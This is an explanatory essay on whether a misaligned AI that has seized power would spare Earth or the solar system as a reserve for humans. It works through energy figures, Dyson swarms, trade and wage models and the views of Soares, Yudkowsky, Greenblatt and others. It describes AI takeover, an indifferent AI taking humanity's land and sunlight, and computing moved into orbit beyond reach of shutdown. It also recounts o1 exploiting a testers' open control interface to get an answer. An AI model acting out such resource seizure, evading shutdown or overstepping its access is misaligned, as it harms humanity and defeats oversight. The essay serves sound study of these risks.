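# Earth or the solar system as a reserve for humanity while a misaligned AI expands

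## What a reserve would be, and the quantities involved

A reserve for humanity is a place that stays habitable for humans while an AI uses everything around it. The idea comes up in discussions of AI takeover, usually when someone asks what would happen to people after they lost control. Earth is a tiny part of space, so perhaps the AI would expand outward and leave humans some or all of the Earth, or even the whole solar system. The scenario is speculative. No AI has taken power, and nobody has built the larger machinery it involves. But the physics is ordinary, and a reader can check most of the numbers with a calculator.

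The AI in the scenario is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and it has taken effective control. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" for cases where AIs seize effectively all power, go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and are not controlled by any other group of humans. There may be one such AI or many. Greenblatt distinguishes deaths that may occur in the struggle for power from later deaths that may result from what the AI builds. A reserve could prevent only the later deaths, so it would be for people who survived the takeover.

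The industrial expansion is the rapid growth of AI-run mining, manufacturing and energy use, first on Earth and then in space. It could kill people without anyone intending to, much as filling a reservoir drowns the ants in the valley. Whether it does depends partly on how much the AI cares about humans. An indifferent AI places no value, positive or negative, on what happens to them, so it has no wish to hurt them but would not give up any energy for their sake.

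Slight concern is a motive to keep humans alive that is strong enough for the AI to give up a very small share of its resources, something like a billionth. In an exchange under the notes, Greenblatt distinguished it from a slight preference. An AI might like humans to exist but still always prefer one more galaxy, and that AI would not have slight concern in this sense.

### How large a reserve could be

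The smallest reserve is a sealed habitat. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little motivation to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but still keep people alive in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software ("uploads"), which Greenblatt counts as survival if the people consent or would consent on reflection. Nate Soares (2023), in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, does not rule out a small human future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in a zoo kept by aliens, or, with luck, around a star of its own.

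The next size up could be a region of the Earth, like a national park. Air, water and heat would still cross its borders, so if industry elsewhere raised the planet's temperature by thirty degrees, an open-air region would warm too. A regional reserve therefore needs either a limit on what the AI does to the rest of the planet, or so much roofing and cooling that it becomes a large sealed habitat.

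For humans to keep the whole Earth, the planet would have to stay intact, sunlight would have to keep reaching it, and any industry on it would have to give off little heat. Most of the argument about reserves concerns one of this size.

With the solar system as a reserve, humans would also keep the Sun and the other planets, and the AI would have to get its energy from other stars. Such a reserve could still confine people. Soares mentions a version, which he thinks improbable, in which humanity is kept in the solar system permanently and held to a low level of technology. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI could spare people both restrictions while giving up little.

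### The energy figures

Energy is the easiest way to compare these sizes. At the Earth's distance, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. Multiplying that by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit gives the Sun's total output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W. The notes to *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants* (2015), an International Astronomical Union standard, give this value.

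The Earth catches only what falls on its disc. UCAR, a consortium of American universities for atmospheric research, multiplies the same 1,361 watts by the disc's area and gets 174 petawatts, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of that disc divided by the area of the sphere. With R for the Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

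That is one part in 2.2 billion. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do the same calculation and get 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. The figure is widely used in the debate about reserves, often rounded to "less than a billionth".

Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W according to SEOS's *Thermal Radiation*, a teaching text from the University of Oldenburg. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025. Human energy use therefore averages about 1.9 × 10¹³ W, roughly one nine-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

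People could live on much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in the institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That figure counts only the energy bodies burn. Growing the food takes much more, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them.

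| Quantity | Power (W) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Nearly all the energy that a factory or a computer uses ends up as waste heat, and a planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a planet settles at the temperature where outgoing radiation matches what it absorbs, called its effective temperature. For the Earth this is about 255 K, or −18 °C, the value that NASA (2015) gives for a bare rock reflecting 30% of its sunlight. The real surface averages about 14 °C because greenhouse gases hold some of the heat in. Anything that adds to the energy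 the Earth has to shed, whether power plants on the ground or hot machinery in the sky, raises the effective temperature, while blocking sunlight lowers it.

### Four steps of expansion, and what each could do to the Earth

Most writers assume that an AI would build industry on Earth, then industry in space, then a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and then expand to other stars. These steps can overlap.

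Expansion starts on Earth because the factories are there. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how it could speed up. Human labour now limits how fast industry grows, but once robots can do nearly all skilled work, factories can produce the parts, robots and power plants for more factories. From current construction times, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months. They also see plenty of room on the planet, since collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would multiply energy use a hundredfold.

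The earliest dangers would come from the AI's industry on Earth, which could take over the land, strip the biosphere for fuel and material, wreck the climate or heat the planet with its waste heat. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, called climate damage from rapid industrialization a much more important and more plausible threat than collectors around the Sun. If he is right, the worst of the danger would come early, before the AI had much in space.

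Moving industry into space removes the limits on room and heat, and people are already discussing it for commercial reasons. Elon Musk, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in February, predicted that within 36 months space would be the most economical place to put AI, and added that "the only place you can really scale is space." Factories that move into orbit stop heating the ground. But an industry that can lift planetary quantities of rock might also start to mine the Earth for material, and Greenblatt lists taking the planet apart among the ways in which expansion could kill everyone.

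Large-scale solar power in space leads towards a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson published the idea in 1960. In a review of the subject, Wright (2020) quotes him explaining that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, and calling a solid shell, the form shown in popular pictures, "mechanically impossible". MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that even a sparse swarm, catching a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would raise energy use more than a billionfold.

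The swarm's collectors would shade the Earth when they passed between it and the Sun. Full daylight therefore requires a Sun–Earth gap, a space between the Sun's disc and the Earth that stays clear of collectors. Soares writes that without this gap the biosphere freezes. Even with a gap, the collectors around it would radiate waste heat, and some of it would reach the Earth. The AI might later turn to star lifting, the removal of matter from the Sun for fuel or material. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might come to control space, puts star lifting after the swarm and before expansion through the galaxy. A lighter Sun would shine differently, so star lifting could change the Earth's daylight even if the gap stayed clear.

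An AI could reach other stars with probes that copy themselves from local material on arrival. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes limits on how quickly such probes can travel but none on whether they can eventually arrive. All the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach is called the cosmic endowment. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts it at about 4 billion galaxies, a figure that traces back to Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 work on intergalactic travel.

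Probes heading for other galaxies do not harm the Earth directly, but the rush to launch them could do serious harm. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as many of them as possible has a reason to hurry from the first day, when all its industry is still on Earth among people.

The steps could also follow one another faster than their sizes suggest. Going from humanity's present energy use to all the sunlight that hits the Earth takes about 13 doublings, and reaching the whole output of the Sun takes another 31. At one doubling a year, humanity would reach the first limit in about 13 years and the second in about 44. At 15% growth a year, the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith consider for an electricity system driven by AI, their formula gives about 60 years to the first limit and about 200 to the second. These figures assume steady growth, but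 the speed of building a swarm would also depend on mining and manufacturing.

The Earth's half-billionth is a share of the Sun's light, and is different from Greenblatt's estimate that an AI would probably lose less than a billionth of the cosmic endowment by sparing the Earth, mostly through delay.

### Three views

There are three main views on whether an AI would leave a reserve. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AI to move into space because most of the resources are there, as TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reported from his talk at a United Nations AI summit. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that an AI indifferent to humans would go to space and take the Earth as well. Greenblatt and Christiano think sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that slight concern for them would probably be enough.

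The dispute between the last two camps is largely about whether a misaligned AI would have any motive to keep humans alive, either of its own or because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt accepts that if AIs held all the power and had no such motive, everyone would die. Schmidhuber's view raises the separate question of whether an AI with plenty of resources elsewhere would still have a use for the small fraction at home.

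Other disagreements concern how much an AI would give up by leaving a reserve. A billionth of the endowment is still several galaxies, and an AI with only a faint liking for humans might find that too much. Even a short delay could seriously disadvantage an AI that has rivals. A reserve is also physically possible only if the Earth stays cool enough while industry grows on its surface and still gets enough sunlight once solar collectors are built in space.

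## The view that AI would leave Earth because space has more to offer

In the 2017 talk that TelecomTV reported, Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would realize, as people did long ago, that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space." He expects them to use the sunlight that now escapes unused. He thinks AIs will set their own goals and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes his 2016 forecast of the first step, "trillions of self-replicating robot factories on the asteroid belt" by 2050.

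These are predictions about where AI will go. They leave open what it would do with the planet it came from.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, predicts in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back." He sees no reason for humans and AIs to fight, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated and which almost all of them left, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

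Tipler's comparison with human migration out of the Rift Valley does not support his view much. The migrants who settled the rest of the world did not empty the valley, and millions of people live there today. Tipler also thinks AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, and he gives no physical reason why they would treat the Earth differently. He relies partly on the expectation that AIs will be born with the non-violent attitude of scientists, which is a much friendlier assumption than indifference.

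### What space offers a machine

The physical case for leaving is strong, and energy is the largest part of it. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin about an economy run by AI, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates that harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts for each living person. A human body uses 100 watts, 20 of them in the brain, so at the efficiency of biology this could power 50,000 AI minds or 10,000 robots per person. Shulman puts the solar energy and the capacity to shed heat in the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's, which matches the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about half a billionth.

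A solar panel also collects more energy in space, where there is no night or weather. In *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi compares the 1,360 watts per square metre that a panel receives in orbit around the Sun with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He estimates the real advantage at ten to fifteen times.

Heat is more complicated. A single computer is easier to cool on Earth, where air and water carry its heat away, though waste heat limits how much industry the whole planet can hold. A machine in space needs its own radiators. An ideal black surface at 27 °C, facing empty sky, radiates

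σT⁴ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 460 watts per square metre.

In space, a square metre of solar panel that turns 22% of sunlight into electricity produces about 300 watts, so the computer it powers needs roughly two-thirds of a square metre of radiator to shed its heat. That is a lot of extra hardware, but an AI could keep adding panels and radiators without warming anything it cared about.

Space also lacks the air and water that corrode machines on Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) called the sunlit vacuum "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics" as it is lethal for living things. This slightly overstates how benign space is, because radiation damages electronics there, but Bardi considers that problem solvable with shielding and spare parts.

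The last advantage is weak gravity. Lifting a kilogram out of a planet's gravity takes at least ½v² joules, where v is the escape velocity in metres per second:

| Starting point | Escape velocity (km/s) | Minimum energy (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 | 63 |
| Mars | 5.0 | 13 |
| Moon | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Lifting material off most asteroids takes almost no energy. Bardi accepts that the Earth has unusually good ores, because its geology has concentrated metals into deposits, but he says the Moon has plenty of silicon and aluminium and the asteroids have plenty of iron and nickel. An AI building in space would therefore have good reasons to get its bulk materials there.

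But gravity would not protect the Earth for long from an AI with abundant power. The 300-watt panel would collect 63 megajoules in about two and a half days. Rockets waste most of the energy they use, so the actual time would be longer, perhaps many times longer, but a panel lasts for years. Gravity affects where an AI would mine first, but it does much less to stop the AI from mining the Earth later for something it wanted.

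### Bardi's treeline

Bardi's main argument comes from ecology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Biologists call this competitive exclusion, the rule that two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Bardi thinks humans and AIs will compete in this way for land, which people need for crops and AIs for solar panels, and that AIs would win. In the extreme case, they would cover the whole planet with silicon.

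Species that need the same resource can coexist by living in different places. Trees shade out grass almost everywhere, but above a certain altitude trees cannot grow and grass can. Bardi expects a similar "treeline" between AIs and humans. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and work badly in rainforests, in monsoon regions, and beyond about 60° latitude. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

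He admits that AIs could put panels there anyway, but he thinks a shortage of minerals would stop them. If an AI can build only a limited number of panels, it will put each one where it can produce the most power, first in the deserts and then increasingly in space. So the boundary depends on panels being scarcer than good places to put them.

The treeline on a mountain stays put because trees die above it, but a solar panel in a cloudy valley still produces some power. Good places in space would last for a while, but perhaps not long by human standards. If energy use doubled every year, they would run out in about 44 years. Once the AI had filled them, the poor places on Earth would be among the few left.

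Even in his hopeful version, Bardi expects AIs to keep some equatorial land and mine whatever ores people have left, while humans live in the temperate and polar regions. He suggests that AIs might keep the climate stable and trade for organic compounds, because living cells may make some of these compounds better than any factory in space. In that case, the Earth's survival would depend on its remaining useful to AIs.

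### Moravec's robots and their way back

Moravec worked out a similar division decades earlier, in much more detail. In *The Age of Robots*, robot companies do all the work and people live on the taxes the companies pay. Moravec describes this as a long, comfortable retirement for the human race. The companies move their large projects into space, partly because taxes on big, dangerous plants on Earth are high and partly because their research needs more room and energy. People may improve their bodies within limits, but anyone who wants to become a superintelligent machine has to give up their legal rights and leave Earth, and receives a payment to start a homestead in space.

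In Moravec's account, the law reserves the Earth for humans. Voters make the rules, engineers build obedience to them into the companies, and law-abiding companies police the others. A misaligned AI that had taken power would not be bound by such rules, so Moravec's picture of humans living comfortably on Earth is poor evidence of what it would do.

Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought companies that had lost their parent firms would rewrite themselves once they were far from people and taxes, and the laws built into them would matter less and less. They would compete with one another and with former humans, and those that fell behind would probably become raw material for others. He thought the same might routinely happen to "humans who dally too long on slow Earth".

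Moravec (1992) wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as organizations of robots grow, less of their territory is undeveloped frontier, and success depends increasingly on making better use of the matter they already have. An AI can grow without disturbing its neighbours while there are still empty asteroids. Once those run out, any matter that others use inefficiently becomes attractive, including Earth's, since farms and forests do far less computation than computers made from the same matter could.

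In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired interview by Platt, Moravec describes a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge, producing "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines turn the local material into more machines, use all the available sunlight, and become a sphere of computation that expands toward the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt. He was cheerful about it because he thought the takeover would be painless and the machines would recreate humans in simulation out of interest in their own past.

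Moravec agrees with Schmidhuber and Tipler that advanced machines will go to space, but he does not agree that they will stay away from Earth. However, his forecast assumes many machines competing intensely. A single AI without rivals would be under less pressure, though it might still want the energy.

### Speeding up the move

Noah Smith, an economist who writes a popular newsletter, wants to use the attractions of space deliberately. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), he explained why he was not very afraid that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes the core of the piece. Smith asks why an AI able to use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals would leave any for people, and he offers two suggestions.

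One proposal is to let AIs change their own goals. An AI that could do so might give itself a "bliss point", a level of consumption beyond which more of anything adds nothing, and then it would have no use for the rest of the universe. The other is to speed up the development of space. Space is hostile to humans but much less so to robots and computers, so building there would reduce competition between people and AIs for resources. In a March 2024 email exchange in Newman and Smith, *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Smith had earlier favoured limits on the electricity that data centres can use. Developing space would instead give AI more to use elsewhere, so that it needs less of what people live on.

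This could work well for AIs that pay for what they use, since their next data centre would go into orbit if power and land were cheaper there. But an AI that has taken control does not have to pay anyone, and only physical constraints would still hold it back. Moving AI off the Earth early would also make it less dependent on people before anyone knew whether it was aligned. Leicht, in *Escape Velocity*, points out that plans for dealing with a runaway AI usually involve sending troops to the data centres or cutting their power, which would be very hard to do in space, where much of the computing built in the 2030s could be.

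Companies are trying to build data centres in orbit but have launched few satellites so far. newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026), a tally dated 31 July, lists 13 launched satellites, twelve from the Chinese company ADASPACE and one from the American start-up Starcloud, which plans 88,000. Starcloud's satellite weighs 60 kilograms and was the first to run an Nvidia H100 chip in orbit, according to the automated news digest Observatory Agent Phenomenology.

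The money and the plans are much larger. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). In China, the start-up Orbital Chenguang has $8.4 billion in credit lines, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Orbital Computation* (2026). On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, each 70 to 75 metres in size according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX had launched none of them by the end of July. The first is to be in orbit by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*. A week after the approval, Nvidia presented a computing system redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space,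 Working With SpaceX*).

FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling its project a "first step" towards harnessing the Sun's full power. The step would be very small, since Fierce Network's *Space data centers* gives the planned computing power as 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite. At that rate, a million tonnes would use 10¹¹ watts, about half a percent of humanity's present energy use. People would make all of this hardware on Earth, from Earth's minerals, and launch it from the ground, so a move into space would mean more industry on Earth in its early years.

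### What the view still has to show

The two-billion-to-one ratio is good evidence that a growing AI would end up with nearly all its industry in space, but the AI could use the Earth as well. Shulman imagines an economy that keeps building panels and computers until another one is not worth building. By that standard, an AI would use the Earth if the gains exceeded the resources required, however small the Earth is compared with everything else. An indifferent AI would not count human deaths as a loss.

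Defenders of the view therefore need to explain why the AI would not take the last half-billionth of the Sun's output, the share that reaches Earth. A bliss point, beyond which more resources have no value to the AI, would be enough if the AI had already reached it. A permanent shortage of solar panels might also be enough. Defenders also have to explain why the AI would spare Earth at the start, when its mines, factories and launch sites are all there and it cannot yet reach the resources in space.

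## The view that an indifferent AI would take Earth as well

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that nearly everything an AI could use is in space. They argue that an AI indifferent to humans would expand into space and take the Earth too, because having plenty elsewhere is no reason to leave a small amount behind. Soares made this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), and Yudkowsky in his 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

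### Using both the Sun and the Earth

Soares imagines a sceptic asking why the AI would not leave people alone and mine asteroids, since Earth has so little of the universe's energy. His first answer is that Earth would freeze once the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, so the AI could kill everyone without touching the planet or wanting anything on it.

He also thinks the sceptic is wrong to compare the biosphere's energy with the Sun's, which is far greater, because the AI can use both. It gains from burning the biosphere as long as that releases more energy than the AI uses to collect it. With the extra energy it could think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

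Soares says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. If that is right for the land, where nearly all living matter is, burning all the living matter there would release about 4 × 10²² joules. Humanity would take around 70 years to use that much energy at its present rate, and the Sun emits it in about a tenth of a millisecond. So forests could be useful fuel for an AI that is still building its first factories, but they would add almost nothing to the energy supply of one that already had a Dyson swarm.

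Earth's rock would be worth more to such an AI. Lifting the first kilogram off the Earth takes 63 megajoules, and later ones take less because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. Taking the whole Earth apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which equals seven and a half days of the Sun's output. An AI with a full Dyson swarm could supply that energy if it had a use for the material.

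The freezing argument assumes less than the other two, because it works even if the Earth is worthless to the AI. Mining the planet takes effort, so an AI might not do it for a long time. But a swarm of solar collectors would block the Earth's sunlight unless the AI deliberately kept the gap between the Sun and the Earth clear and gave up the energy that collectors there would have caught. Soares adds that the AI would have a separate reason to kill people, because they might build a rival AI.

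### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky was answering people who said that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light is

$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77.

Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but nobody would expect him to do so just because he is rich. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky writes that such a prediction depends almost entirely on whether Arnault wants to send the money, and very little on his $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, the stranger would have little chance of receiving $77, because the fortune covers about 2.2 billion payments of that size and there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than that.

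Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the comparison. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is around 0.1% of his wealth and a far larger share than the half-billionth in question. Another proposed a different story, in which Arnault seizes your company when it earns $77 a year and builds it up until it earns $170 billion, and you then ask him for $77 a year so that you do not starve. Most people would expect him to agree.

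These are fair objections to the choice of Arnault, who has ordinary human sympathies. But in each version he pays because he feels something for the person asking, and an indifferent AI by definition does not. The pension story does show that the AI's position would differ from that of someone choosing among billions of possible gifts, because people already live on Earth and the AI has to do something about them one way or the other. An AI with even a weak preference about what happened to them might therefore spare them, but an indifferent one would decide by how much energy it stood to gain.

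### Why some AI would want all the sunlight

All this assumes that an AI would want that much energy. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges the assumption and raises the possibility that every superintelligence would use a few gigawatts and then stop.

His first reply is that if an AI turned out to be easygoing, developers would keep building new ones until they had one that was more ambitious. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would carry on.

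Yudkowsky also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program on another machine, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control interface the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn without feeling anything about pawns. A version that let its opponent keep a pawn once it was sure of winning would be more complicated to build.

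The o1 case is good evidence of persistence, but the task ended once the model had the answer, and the model then had no further use for the network. An AI would have reason to take all the sunlight only if it had a goal that it could always achieve a little more of.

Yudkowsky expects training to produce messy goals with many parts, at least one of which would be open-ended. Suppose an AI has a hundred aims, and that 99 of them are satisfied once it has spent a certain amount of energy on each. If x is the energy spent on an aim and c is the amount that satisfies it, the AI's overall score might be

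U = min(x₁, c₁) + … + min(x₉₉, c₉₉) + 0.000001 × x₁₀₀.

At first the AI would use almost no energy on the hundredth aim, because energy used on the others raises its score a million times more. But once the other 99 are satisfied, only the hundredth can still raise the score, so all the remaining energy in the universe would go to it despite its tiny weight. Yudkowsky adds that limits make a goal more complex, so training is less likely to produce them by accident. Even a lazy AI might find that building a hard-working one to serve it takes the least effort.

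This is a serious problem for Noah Smith's hope that an AI would reach a bliss point, since every part of its goal would need one. But Yudkowsky gives no measurement of how often training produces a goal with an open-ended part, and an AI with no open-ended aims would not need the Earth's sunlight. If there are many AIs, the others might also stop an ambitious one from achieving its goal.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect people

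Another hope is that people could trade their labor for sunlight. This relies on comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that someone has a comparative advantage in making a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse at making everything can have a comparative advantage, and both sides gain if each makes what it is relatively good at and they trade.

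Yudkowsky accepts all this. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But in such examples each side keeps its own labour and land. The result changes if the stronger side can take the other's land.

Suppose an AI and a group of people each have one plot of land, and both want lamps, which need one solar panel and one battery each. In a year, the AI can make 100 panels, 100 batteries, or any mix adding up to 100. The people can make 12 panels, 24 batteries, or a mix in between. Without trade, the AI makes 50 lamps and the people make 8.

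The AI is better at making both parts, but it gives up a whole panel for each battery it makes, while the people give up only half a panel. So the people make 24 batteries and trade 15 of them for 9 panels, enough for 9 lamps. The AI makes 62 panels and 38 batteries, and has 53 of each after the trade. Both sides are better off than without the trade. But if the AI takes the second plot and works it with its own machines, it gets another 50 lamps.

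| Arrangement | AI's lamps per year | People's lamps per year |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 8 |
| Trade | 53 | 9 |
| The AI takes the land | 100 | 0 |

Trade is worth 3 lamps a year to the AI, and the land is worth 50. The AI therefore does better by taking the land, unless doing so would lose it at least 47 lamps a year. Forcing the people to hand over everything they made would not change this, because 24 free batteries would bring the AI only to 62 lamps.

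The usual historical example is the horse. *What about the horses?*, which defends the value of human labour, grants that horses must still have had a comparative advantage at something after engines arrived. Their numbers collapsed anyway, because a horse's work has to cover the cost of its feed. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. He expects a capable AI to be able to turn people's atoms into better trading partners.

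Barnett shows that wages could fall too low to live on even if nobody seized anything. In his model, output depends on labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

Here A stands for technology, and AIs that can do any job count as labour. Land is fixed, so doubling both labour and capital multiplies the wage by 2⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, each doubling cuts wages by about 7%, and thirteen doublings cut them by about 60%. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he expects it to reach physical limits eventually. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

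He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. But if an AI had taken control, dividends and welfare would last only as long as it respected property and law, and charity would require it to care about people.

### Economists who expect the AI to hold back

Some economists think that an AI could be ruthless and still leave people a living. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. It can take everything at once and get S, but people then produce little, so it gets only s in each later year. Or it can tax them and get T every year. If δ is how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's, it prefers to tax when

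δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be that patient. Like a farsighted dictator, it would leave people enough to keep them productive.

The weak point is s, the amount the AI gets after taking everything. Thompson assumes that s is less than the tax, because nobody else would mine as much zinc. If the AI's own machines could produce 12 a year from the same mines, taking the mines would be better for the AI at any level of patience, and a patient AI would gain the most. Thompson argues that comparative advantage would lead the AI to leave the mining to people, since it could use its processing power for harder problems. But an AI that can build more machines does not have to take any off other work to mine, whereas it cannot easily make more land or sunlight.

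Salib and Goldstein (2026), in a law review article on AI rights, argue that contracts could keep the peace because an AI would eventually gain more from repeated trade than from a single attack. In their example, an AI gets 5,000 units by attacking people who have not attacked it and 3 from each exchange, so it gains more from trade after 1,667 exchanges. They add that if people had nothing left to offer, the AI's best strategy would again be to take their resources. Selling land to the AI would therefore keep the peace only until the land was gone.

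Their proposal is for a world in which people still have courts and can fight back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the more general point that negotiation works when power is roughly balanced. An invasive species that moves into another species' niche does not need that species to survive, unlike a predator, which needs some of its prey left alive to eat next year. The paper considers the invasive species the better comparison for AI, because developers design AI to do what people do.

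Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of North America, where the settlers often gained more from the land than they could have from trading with the people who lived on it. The history is more complicated but mostly supports him. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied this history in a 1994 article, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* summarizes. From the founding of the United States until about 1830, treaties were frequent and battles rare. After that, war became the main way to settle disputes. According to The American Conservative, Anderson and McChesney explained the pattern by the relative costs of fighting and bargaining.

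Indigenous nations lost land even during the peaceful period. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) found that they lost it faster where settlement in neighbouring counties was greater. The federal government at first recognized these nations as sovereign, but during the nineteenth century Congress, the courts and presidents changed the rules in the settlers' favour. An AI that had already taken control would lose much less by fighting than the United States did.

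### Conservation

In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether AIs might protect people, just as people spend money on protecting animals that bring them no profit. They mainly argue that an AI probably would not have this drive, since they expect its desires to be strange. They also argue that the drive would do people little good even if the AI had it.

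Human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little attention. Many people would happily eradicate malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their flesh. Given the technology, people might well alter the flies to cause less pain or to lay their eggs elsewhere. People want to preserve nature, but they also want other things, including less suffering.

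An AI's other aims could distort its wish to preserve humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might find some human states of mind as objectionable as people find the screwworm, and breed humans without loneliness or without music. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they also consider an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on giving free people what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, including somebody's wish for humanity to end.

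This is a good reason to doubt that the AI would leave people as they are, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill them. People who like pandas do keep pandas alive, and national parks hold many species that no visitor has heard of. One LessWrong commenter noted that the Earth makes up about a fifth of a percent of the planets' mass, which is probably no larger than the share of the Earth's land that people set aside for parks. Another replied that this land is worth less than its area suggests, which is partly why people could spare it.

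### An assumption that Soares grants

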